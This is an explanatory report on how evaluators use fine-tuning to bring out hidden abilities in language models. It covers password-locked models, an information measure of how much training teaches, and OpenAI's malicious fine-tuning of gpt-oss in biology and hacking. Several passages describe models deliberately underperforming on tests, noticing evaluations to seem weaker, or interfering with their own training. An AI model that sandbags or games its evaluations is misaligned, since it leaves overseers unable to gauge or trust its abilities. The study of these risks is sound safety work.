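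Training models not to refuse also failed, although it had worked in some earlier experiments. Taylor and colleagues note that those experiments often used training data much more similar to the tests. In their own runs, refusals fell to almost zero while scores on most tests got worse. A developer that tests a helpful-only model can't conclude from the absence of refusals that the model is performing as well as it can.

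Oak's gain makes it hard to treat a rise in score after training as a measure of hidden ability. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by only 13 points, while training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. Either the password failed to bring out everything Oak could do, or much of the gain from training came from something other than removing the underperformance. The procedure probably also inflated all of these figures somewhat, because the team kept whichever checkpoint gained most on the evaluation itself.

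If an evaluator wants an upper limit, it doesn't matter that training also improves an ordinary model, because the gain only brings the measured score closer to the best the model can reach. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to train models on the same kind of task as the test to remove possible underperformance, but not to rely on this training to detect it. The evidence is narrow, though. Both underperforming models in the final game came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the tests had clear right answers. Training might also work less well on a model that underperformed for reasons of its own.

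### Measuring how little training is enough

The password experiments suggest another test. If a few examples produce a large gain, the model probably had most of the ability already. Donoway and colleagues, including Fabien Roger, who also worked on the password study, turn this idea into a number they call excess description length.

The calculation starts with how surprising each correct answer is to the model. If the model gives the correct answer *y* to a question *x* a probability of *p*, the surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. An answer with a probability of one quarter costs 2 bits, and one with a probability of one half costs 1 bit. During the first pass through *n* training examples, the evaluator records the cost of each answer just before the model trains on it. The total is

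MDL = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

where pᵢ₋₁ is the probability from the model as it stood after *i* − 1 examples. (MDL stands for minimum description length.) The evaluator then measures *L*, the finished model's average cost per answer on new questions, and subtracts what *n* such answers would cost:

EDL = MDL − *n* · *L*

The result measures how much the model learned from the examples that also helps it with new ones.

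Suppose two models start by guessing at four-option questions, which gives a loss of 2 bits per answer. Both train on 100 questions and end up with a loss of 0.3 bits per answer, which means they give the right option a probability of about 81%. The first reaches that level after five questions. Its total loss is 5 × 2 + 95 × 0.3 = 38.5 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.3 = 30 leaves an EDL of 8.5 bits. The second improves steadily over the whole set, so its loss averages 1.15 bits per answer and totals 115 bits, which leaves an EDL of 85 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second needed ten times as much information from the data.

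EDL per example also changes differently in the two cases as the dataset grows. If the fast learner trained on 200 questions, its EDL would still be 8.5 bits, so its EDL per question would halve. Donoway and colleagues expect this steady decline when training brings out an existing ability. When training teaches a new one, EDL per example may rise at first, because the model can't do the task until it has seen enough of the parts. If a type of attack required 20 separate techniques and each example showed one at random, a model would need about 72 examples on average to see all of them.

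#### What the measurements found

Donoway and colleagues preview experiments on Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the most useful one, they taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication, before training it on the target task. This cut the information the model needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and its learning pattern changed from that of teaching an ability to that of uncovering one. The experiment is good evidence that the measure responds to what a model has already learned, because the researchers changed that themselves.

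*Bits That Count* applies the same measure to a wider range of tasks, including science questions and multi-step reasoning. It also finds that bringing out an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a few bits from one example are sometimes enough to bring out much of a model's best performance.

Another approach is to restrict how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, fewer than the 131,000 that the small adapter described earlier uses for a single matrix. If an evaluator gets most of a gain from so few parameters, the training can't have stored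 much new knowledge in them.

Part of a quick gain from fine-tuning may come only from learning the answer format. A model that has already learned the answers may lose points by writing them in the wrong form, and it can learn the right form quickly. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) gives a theoretical account in which, when the facts are already familiar, the excess error from an unfamiliar format shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n* for *n* examples, so relatively few examples are enough. Donoway and colleagues suggest counting only the words that contain the answer, so that this early improvement doesn't hide slower learning.

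If a model shows an ability after a little training, that doesn't prove it had the ability all along. In the auditing study, one demonstration of tic-tac-toe took most models to nearly 100%, including ordinary ones. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. A low EDL can have a similarly simple explanation, because EDL measures how well a model predicts answers, not how it arrives at them. The method also depends on the training algorithm, and so far it covers only supervised fine-tuning.

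### Giving the same data to a weaker model

An evaluator can make a rougher check without this mathematics by fine-tuning a weaker model on the same tasks. If the tasks teach hacking well, they should also help a model that had little skill to begin with. If they mostly bring out existing skill, the weaker model should gain much less.

For the hacking challenges, the evaluator might choose an older and smaller model that can use the same tools. It gets the same 175 training tasks, the same number of passes through the data and the same test. Suppose its score rises from 7 challenges to 10 while the main model's score rises from 14 to 32:

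| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 14 of 70 (20%) | 32 of 70 (46%) | 18 challenges (26 points) |
| Weaker model | 7 of 70 (10%) | 10 of 70 (14%) | 3 challenges (4 points) |

The main model's gain was larger by 15 challenges, or about 21 percentage points. If the four scores vary independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 40 points. Testing all the models on the same challenges would normally narrow the interval, since models tend to fail the same ones. The result suggests that the training data alone don't explain the gain, and that something already present in the main model before the training also mattered.

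More capable models often learn faster, so the main model may have learned from the data what the weaker one couldn't, and its gain need not reflect a hidden hacking skill. The evaluator can look into this by repeating the comparison with 5, 20 and 80 training tasks. If the main model makes most of its gain from the first five, fast learning is a less convincing explanation.

Similar gains would be ambiguous too. The trusted reference model in the auditing study gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks after training on one demonstration. Taylor and colleagues found that it gained the same 10 points when the demonstration was a programming problem instead. Neither demonstration is likely to have taught it much reasoning, so both probably fixed something general, such as the way it laid out its answers. A gain in the weaker model in a comparison therefore doesn't prove that the data taught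 the skill, because that model may have hidden ability of its own.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Much of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the demonstrations contain information that the model may lack. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from its own attempts and their scores, and researchers disagree about whether such training can do more than make existing behaviour more frequent.

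*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning mostly uncovers abilities a model already has. The study compares models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained this way do better when each model has one attempt at a problem, but the original models solve more problems when each has many attempts.

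An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 problems, and the untrained model has a 10% chance of solving each of 80 of them and can't solve the other 20. After training, it has a 90% chance of solving each of 60 of those 80 and can't solve the remaining 40. Its expected pass@1 rises from 8% to 54%. With 100 attempts per problem, though, the untrained model solves practically all of its 80 problems, while the trained model solves only its 60. Training has made the model much more reliable on those 60 problems, but it can no longer solve 20 that it could solve before.

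*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also finds that the untrained models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers. It contrasts this with distillation, where a model learns from a stronger model's answers and could gain new ways of reasoning. When an evaluation trains a model on a stronger model's demonstrations, as both the password and auditing studies did, some of the gain may therefore come from the stronger model's ability.

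The opposing view, that fine-tuning teaches new abilities, is common in descriptions of how developers build reasoning models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards as a way to teach new capabilities. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason at length from rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. The example shows a large improvement in what the model does, but not how often the model would have found the same solutions in hundreds of attempts before reinforcement learning.

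Part of the disagreement is over what should count as having an ability. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. That may be enough for an attacker who can check each attempt, but if nobody can tell which attempt is right, the model is of little practical use unless it succeeds nearly every time. Allowing many attempts can also reward luck, since random guessing would solve almost every four-option question within 100 tries.

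A model that masters easy problems during reinforcement learning may start to solve harder ones occasionally, and further training can then reinforce those successes. A long enough run could reach solutions that the original model would practically never have produced. The pass@k results from 2025 don't rule this out for longer runs or different tasks, so when reinforcement learning improves a model's score, an evaluator can't assume that users of the served model could have got the same results without it.

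### When elicitation puts a limit on risk

An evaluator who wants an upper limit on a model's abilities cares less about whether fine-tuning uncovered an ability or taught it than about whether any ability is still hidden. According to Redwood Research, a developer must meet three conditions before treating the score after task-specific fine-tuning as a limit on what the model itself might do in deployment. The developer must show that whatever makes the model underperform on the test also appears in the training tasks, that the training signal penalises it, and that training removes it.

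If a developer would rather show that deliberate underperformance is unlikely, Redwood Research suggests checking whether the model can think of such a strategy, whether its scores fit the trend from smaller models, and whether it does worse on hard tasks than on easy ones, as expected. Redwood judged that models at the time could barely reason this way, but that judgement is now out of date. Taylor and colleagues cite work in which frontier models noticed they were being tested and adjusted their performance to resemble weaker systems. Their own team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

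#### The training tasks may miss the problem

If the developer splits tasks at random and has enough of them, any kind of underperformance in the test set should also appear in training. Dangerous tasks are often too scarce for this to work. Redwood Research gives a hypothetical example with ten tasks, five for training and five for testing. If a model holds back on only one of them, that task has an even chance of falling in the test set, where training can't correct it. Oak is a real model whose underperformance was too narrow for training on other tasks to correct.

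Developers may also choose training tasks that differ from the test, because they don't want to teach the skill they are measuring. Redwood Research thinks that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave whenever a certain date appeared in its prompt if someone trained it specifically to do that. Success on such a test after training would reveal little about the original model. Using training tasks less like the test reduces the risk of teaching the skill, but increases the risk that the model will hold back only on the test. No choice of tasks removes both risks, so an evaluator has to decide which error would be worse.

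Training on demonstrations creates a further mismatch, because the model learns to continue text that someone else wrote but has to continue its own in the test. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the model practises on its own attempts. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can reduce the mismatch by mixing human-written passages into the model's own output.

#### The training signal may reward too little

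Supervised fine-tuning can penalise underperformance only if the demonstrations are at least as good as what the model could do in deployment. In reinforcement learning with human ratings, the raters need to recognise when the model could have done better. Redwood Research thinks people can provide good enough demonstrations and ratings for some time, even with quite capable models, because they can spend a week preparing or judging work that an agent does in five minutes.

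The difficulty may come earlier on tasks where models have particular strengths or work in unfamiliar ways. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training on the experts' demonstrations might remove that habit even if the habit helps the agents. Reinforcement learning can search for better methods, but some tasks allow so many methods that the search may miss the best one.

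#### Training may fail to remove what it penalises

Redwood Research expects a simple habit of holding back to disappear quickly, for the same reason that a few examples can remove refusals. The password and auditing studies support this when good demonstrations of the kind of task being tested were available. Rare underperformance is harder to remove. If a model holds back on one training task in 200, fixing it barely improves the average score, so training does little to correct it. The remaining underperformance may still matter if a single dangerous success is enough to cross the threshold. A developer can allow for a small shortfall with a safety margin, but only if it knows roughly how large the shortfall might be.

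Training may be unable to elicit some abilities. A model that learns to absorb new information over several days of work might also be able to do so over a month, even though nobody trained it on tasks that long. If the model then underperformed on month-long tasks, the developer might have no practical way to correct this through training. A sufficiently capable model might also interfere with its own training.

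Redwood Research considers experiments with models built to underperform the best evidence that an elicitation method works, particularly if the method succeeds on several different kinds of underperformance. But a model that came to underperform by itself might respond differently. Researchers also need to know the model's full ability to check whether a method recovered it, so they cannot run this test on an ability that nobody has yet brought out.

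## Fine-tuning in biology and cybersecurity evaluations

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning. Their study is one of the most complete public accounts of an elicitation run on a large model.

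Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. These figures describe the model as released, but an attacker can modify it before using it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Users were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month after its release.

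*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions OpenAI wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High capability, a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model at this level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. The second question was whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

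To answer the question about High capability, Wallace and colleagues mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High in both domains. In biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get from the ordinary version by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. To answer the question about open models, they compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three leading open models.

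### The assumed attacker

The imagined attacker had a seven-figure computing budget but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To estimate what such an attacker could do, Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective internal methods for reinforcement learning and ran the model at its highest reasoning setting. They were looking for improvements in particular dangerous areas and didn't expect a dramatic change in the model's general abilities, because OpenAI had already trained it extensively with reinforcement learning.

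The limit on the attacker's budget doesn't clearly rule out training a model like gpt-oss-120b. Training that model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, according to OpenAI. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of an H100 at about $4.50 an hour, so the training run would have cost about $9.5 million. A budget of $1 million would cover about a tenth of that, and one near the top of the seven-figure range would cover nearly all of it. The assumption that the attacker can't build such a model therefore depends heavily on a lack of expertise, data and money for failed experiments.

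Wallace and colleagues left out AI self-improvement, the third area that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from the High threshold there and that a little more training was unlikely to bring it much closer.

The team first trained the model not to refuse, and refusals fell to nearly 0%. They tested this version separately from the versions with further training, so that readers could see how much of any gain came from the model's willingness to answer.

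### Biology

For the biology run, the team continued the reinforcement learning and gave the model a web browser. The model learned to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading what it found. The training data included public and in-house biology questions, browsing tasks, the data for removing refusals, and laboratory protocols to which o3 had added errors. The team included these protocols because, in early experiments, the model lagged furthest behind human experts at finding such errors. Assembling some of this data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so the result is closer to an upper limit on the help a novice could get.

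OpenAI's four main biology tests measure different parts of the work:

| Test | What the model does | Expert baseline | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Answers multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point above o3 and about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finds errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below o3 and the experts, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
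| Gryphon Free Response | Writes long answers about stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, within noise of the other open models |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explains what went wrong in protocols that experts wrote from their own laboratory work | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Below o3 and the experts, clearly above the other open models |

The fine-tuned model therefore beat o3 on only one of the four tests, and by one point. That test may also distinguish poorly between strong models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best open and closed models scored on it within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance.

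TroubleshootingBench gives better evidence on practical skill because its answers are not online. People with PhDs and laboratory experience wrote down procedures they had used themselves, then described what happens when someone gets a step wrong. After quality checks, 52 protocols remained, with three questions each. Even before fine-tuning, gpt-oss did significantly better on this test than the other open models, so at least part of its lead was already present in the version OpenAI planned to release.

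#### How much came from training in biology

The largest gain, on the long-answer test, is also the easiest to misread. The released model scored zero because it refused the questions, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline. It is fairer to compare the fine-tuned model with a version of the released model that doesn't refuse, because these two scores alone could suggest that training taught the model a great deal of biology.

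Wallace and colleagues explain the biology gains in two slightly different ways. When they present the results, they say the model improved partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. Later, when explaining why cybersecurity scores hardly moved, they attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. If the later explanation is right, the specialist biology data added comparatively little, and an attacker could get much of the improvement without it.

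Asking the model the same question several times and taking its most common answer did not help on Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, the only test on which the team reports trying this.

OpenAI had removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To see whether this had held gpt-oss back, the team also removed refusals from o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores and no such reduction in biology data. The two models did about equally well on the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues take this as a hint that an attacker may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. They list not having tried this as a limitation, since many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and reinforcement learning supplies little new knowledge.

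Casper and colleagues cite other work in which filtering was more successful, significantly reducing what models knew about dangerous biology. They suggest that the result may depend on the details of the filter. If a filter works, an evaluation that fine-tunes only with reinforcement learning could underestimate what an attacker could do by training the model on the removed text.

#### The outside tests and the comparison with open models

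SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. They cover work with particular pathogens, basic methods in molecular biology, problems in virology experiments, and expertise that few biologists have. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It looks somewhat stronger here than in OpenAI's own tests, where it mostly trailed o3.

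The team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models it was compared with. An attacker could also fine-tune DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2, so the study underestimates how dangerous those models could become and makes the added risk from gpt-oss look larger than it probably was. This does not affect the comparison with the High threshold, which depends only on what gpt-oss can do.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available. They also warned against judging every release only by how much it adds to existing models, because a series of small additions could together reach a dangerous level.

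### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity run used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden string of text, called a flag, by breaking into a program or decoding a file. The team trained the model on 264 challenges from high-school, collegiate and uncategorised sets, and kept the professional set for the final test. The team used Cybench, a separate public benchmark, to decide when to stop training. The model had a terminal with common hacking tools and could browse the web.

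Afterward, the model scored slightly higher on the professional challenges, but still within the original model's confidence interval and below o3. Some of the study's confidence intervals are several percentage points wide, so the test could have missed a modest gain, though probably not a large one.

The team also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to link several steps into a complete attack. In one, the model had to move between an online retailer's machines and exploit several weaknesses. OpenAI rated four ranges easy and one medium, and expected a security professional to solve all five. Every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints.

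#### Other attempts to raise the score

Because reinforcement learning had helped so little, the team tried other approaches. None added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss to o3's level.

In one attempt, the team used supervised fine-tuning to train gpt-oss on successful solutions from an internal precursor to o3. The team also tried having gpt-oss reword these solutions so that they would look more like its own writing, but neither version helped. In another attempt, gpt-oss proposed several possible next actions at each step and then picked one itself.

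An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of repeated attempts:

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α))

Here *p* is the success rate of one attempt, *k* is the number of attempts, and α reflects how closely the attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and the formula gives the usual pass@k as a percentage. If α is smaller, each new attempt adds less, because the model keeps failing on the same challenges. If *p* is 20%, seven independent attempts would be enough to exceed 75%, but with α at 0.3 it would take about 440.

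The team made what it called a naive estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional set. A well-funded group could make that many attempts on its own computers when searching open-source code for weaknesses, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract attention.

#### Why training helped so little

The changes that had helped in biology did little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help either. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and it found information that advanced the task in only 4%.

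Wallace and colleagues also read the failed attempts and found that most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged how long a tool could run before timing out, wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with tools, ignored hints, and gave up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so the team was not surprised that training on a few hundred hacking challenges did not correct these habits.

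This explanation fits the transcripts, but the training data were also limited. They covered cryptography well but included no real vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. The supervised fine-tuning drew on some of the same challenges, so its failure is only partly independent evidence. The scaffold was also simple, and Wallace and colleagues cite other work in which agents did better when the scaffold kept track of progress and passed parts of the job to helper agents. The study is therefore good evidence that this amount of training on this kind of challenge adds little to a model like gpt-oss, but weaker evidence about the effect of training on a much larger and more varied set of tasks.

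OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the biology and cybersecurity runs and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either domain, even after fine-tuning.

### METR's review

OpenAI had asked outside experts, including METR, to criticise the method before it ran the experiments on gpt-oss. METR received an early draft with preliminary results from o4-mini, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of the trained model's attempts.

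In its review, METR could recommend better elicitation or additional tests only if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. The review took place under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says this process did not change its conclusions, but METR did remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential.

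METR made 17 recommendations and called six of them highly urgent. METR explains that several concerned ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A fine-tuned model that beat the experts on ProtocolQA might well count as High.

| Highly urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA | Fixed an earlier version that had overestimated performance, and tested all models again |
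| Train on data more like ProtocolQA | Added the protocols with deliberate errors |
| Show how scores change with more computing at test time | Published this for one evaluation |
| State the attacker's resources and expertise | Described them in the study |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version with only the refusals removed |
| Publish clear criteria for High capability | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish the criteria |

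METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR counts eight.

The missing criteria matter because a tier decision depends on them. OpenAI describes the decision as a holistic judgement based on test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI replied that it had registered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not say what they were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, but they cannot tell how much higher it would have had to score for OpenAI to classify it as High.

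The review also barely covered stronger attackers. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might intend no harm, but anyone could use the weights. Such a company fell outside the threat model, and OpenAI had not asked METR to consider it.

### Larger gains from smaller budgets

Wei and colleagues, from Princeton and other institutions, found that an attacker with eight hours on an H100, costing less than $36, could raise an agent's performance on hacking challenges by more than 40%. This seems at first to contradict the cybersecurity result above.

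The researchers started with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, in an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag tasks. Most of the analysis used InterCode CTF, a collection of 100 challenges from a competition for high-school students. They dropped 10 that the agent could not have solved, for instance because a server no longer existed, and split the rest into 54 for development and 36 for testing. The simulated attacker could retry tasks, allow longer attempts, rewrite the prompt after each failure, train the model on its own successes, or have the model redesign its scaffold, but could not draw on a stronger model or outside knowledge.

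The 40% is a relative gain. The agent began by solving about 58% of the test challenges in one attempt, so an increase of 40% takes it to about 81%. That gain came from rewriting prompts and retrying. The average number of unsolved challenges shows how little of it depended on training:

| Change to the agent | Unsolved challenges out of 36 |
|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 15.1 to 16.2, depending on the estimate |
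| Ten attempts with the same prompt | 7.0 |
| Ten attempts, with a new prompt after each failure | 6.7 |
| Redesigned scaffold, one attempt | 13.2 to 13.4 |
| Fine-tuning for 5 passes, one attempt | 16.8 |
| Fine-tuning for 10 passes, one attempt | 16.6 |

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 33 successful attempts at the development challenges. They report that the model trained for five passes over these attempts consistently beat the original on the test set across different numbers of attempts. But their breakdown of failures, shown in the table, has slightly more unsolved challenges after training than before. These two results are hard to reconcile, and the gain from training was at best modest. After ten passes, the model's answers also became less varied, and it got stuck repeating the same command about twice as often, which makes retrying less useful.

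Training took a lot of time for a small gain. Collecting the examples, fine-tuning for five passes and running the test took 7.1 of the 8 hours, which left time for at most three further attempts at each challenge. Without training, the same 8 hours allowed up to 33 attempts. The Princeton study therefore agrees with the gpt-oss study more than its headline result suggests, since a short round of fine-tuning on hacking challenges did little in both. The studies differ more on retrying, which helped a great deal on high-school challenges and much less on professional ones.

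But an attacker can't always retry. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that return to their starting state from those that keep a record of what has happened. Someone cracking a file on their own computer can start again as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. The attacker then has to improve the agent beforehand, so fine-tuning becomes more attractive relative to retrying. A risk assessment that counts only repeated attempts could miss this.

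#### Gains in smaller models

Reinforcement learning has produced clearer gains in small models. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) describes a program that generates cryptography challenges from 50 families of algorithms, varying the details each time. Training on them significantly improved Llama-3.1-8B, which solved the challenges by writing and running Python code.

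*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the scores of another model with 8 billion parameters by about 6 points on each of two security tests that require analysis, to 75.3% and 70.4%. In one of these tests, the model had to predict the type of weakness behind a vulnerability. On two tests of security knowledge, its score fell by 2.4 points on one and rose by 0.5 on the other. All these changes are relative to a version of the model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

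These projects aimed to build useful security models, and neither tested whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Their tests also differ from OpenAI's. Still, one plausible reason for the larger gains is that the small models had much less prior training of this kind than gpt-oss. When a developer has already trained a model heavily on code and tools, an evaluator has less room to improve it through fine-tuning.

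### Open-weight models released in 2026

Open models have become much more capable since the gpt-oss study, so its comparison with 2025 models is out of date. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July.

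On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of the attack on average, TechInformed reports. GLM-5.2, which the institutes considered the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June, got to step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so Kimi K3 is further behind the American models than a count of steps shows. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network.

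This range differs from OpenAI's, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But one can no longer safely assume from the gpt-oss results that open models fail at almost any attack with several linked steps. An average step count also doesn't show how far an attacker could get after fine-tuning the model. Training on a few hundred challenges didn't correct the weaknesses that caused the failures on OpenAI's ranges. A model that already gets halfway through an attack may fail for narrower reasons, which training might correct more easily.

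Fine-tuning has become cheap enough for small research groups to include in their evaluations. An independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, submitted in April 2026, included a fine-tuning test that cost less than $500 in computing, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. Developers have also begun to treat such tests as part of a release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step, and describes how security partners examined the Chinese model GLM-5.3 before its developer, Z.AI, published the weights.

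### Why these domains suit the method

Hacking challenges are easy to score because a program can instantly check whether the model has submitted the right flag, and the same check can guide training. Wei and colleagues point out that real attacks often give a similar signal, because an attacker who gets into a protected account or decodes a secret message knows that the method worked.

Biology is harder to score, but evaluators have turned much of it into questions with short answers. A program can mark multiple-choice questions, and a language model can compare a short written answer with the correct one or mark a long answer against a list of points. This scoring is less reliable than checking a flag, as the early version of ProtocolQA showed, but it is far quicker than having someone carry out the procedure in a laboratory.

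Short-answer tests are convenient, but they cover only part of the dangerous activity. Most of OpenAI's biology tests are harmless proxies for difficult steps, and a model that can explain an error in a protocol may not be able to guide a novice through the whole procedure. In cybersecurity, a model could solve many separate challenges without completing any of the cyber ranges. Fine-tuning can bring a test score close to its maximum, but it doesn't make the test more realistic.

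Both fields also have plenty of material to train on. Universities and security companies have run hacking competitions for years and published the challenges, and programs can now generate more. Biologists have published question sets and laboratory protocols. The evaluator can divide this material into training and test sets without first having to invent the tasks, although the rarest and most dangerous skills remain difficult to cover well. Each attempt is also fairly short, so the evaluator can run many. The self-training experiment by Wei and colleagues needed no more computing than one chip provides in a working day.

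Finally, an attacker who has the weights could fine-tune the model as the evaluator does. Many of the datasets are public, and in cybersecurity the attacker may have a strong financial reason to pay for the training. Companies with no malicious intent, such as the biology start-up, also have good reasons to make a model better at laboratory work or at finding security flaws, and these are largely the skills an attacker would want.

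## How much fine-tuning improves agents on long tasks

The fine-tuning runs in biology and cybersecurity mostly used short tasks, not the hours of independent work that an autonomy suite requires. An evaluator who runs such a suite without task-specific fine-tuning understates the model's capabilities by the amount that training would have added. METR made an early estimate of how much additional elicitation could improve GPT-4's performance, and researchers have since trained many open-weight models as agents and published their scores before and after training.

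### METR's study of GPT-4

METR measured two gains in 2024 to estimate roughly how large a safety margin its protocol needs for later improvements. One gain came from OpenAI's general post-training of GPT-4, and the other came from METR's own work on the agent.

GPT-4's success rate on METR's 195 tasks rose from 5% to 30% after OpenAI's post-training, about as much as METR's best agent gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR then improved the prompts and tools and added its model for choosing among proposed actions, and the success rate rose from 30% to 38%. This gain was not statistically significant, as each score had a 95% confidence interval of ±6 points. If the two scores varied independently, the true gain could be from about zero to 16 points.

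METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve an agent dramatically once the developer has competently trained the model to act as one. But METR fine-tuned only the model that rated proposed actions. It used the model that proposed them as OpenAI had released it, and lists fine-tuning that model on human demonstrations among the obvious techniques it left out. METR also had no access to the weights, and OpenAI's interface offered only supervised fine-tuning, probably of a small part of the model. METR thought significantly better results were likely with the weights or a more flexible interface.

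The tasks, which METR called a "grab bag" of 12 families, were also a poor match for long autonomous work. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the score, and the only machine-learning experiment made up 1%. METR chose tasks it expected GPT-4 agents to solve sometimes, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. On the other hand, OpenAI may already have trained GPT-4 on similar tasks, in which case agents would have more room to improve on dangerous ones.

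### Scores before and after agent training

Most published work on training agents concerns software. The usual test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues reported in real Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the project's code, and must find the cause, edit the files and submit a patch. The patch counts as working if it passes a set of hidden tests.

In an early experiment, *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assembled 2,438 similar tasks from other projects and had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt them. It then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 491 of the successful attempts. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) produced training tasks more cheaply by inserting bugs into working code, and fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 5,016 demonstrations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *SWE-Dev* (2025)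 reports a similar gain for another 32-billion-parameter model, which rose about 30 points to 36.6%.

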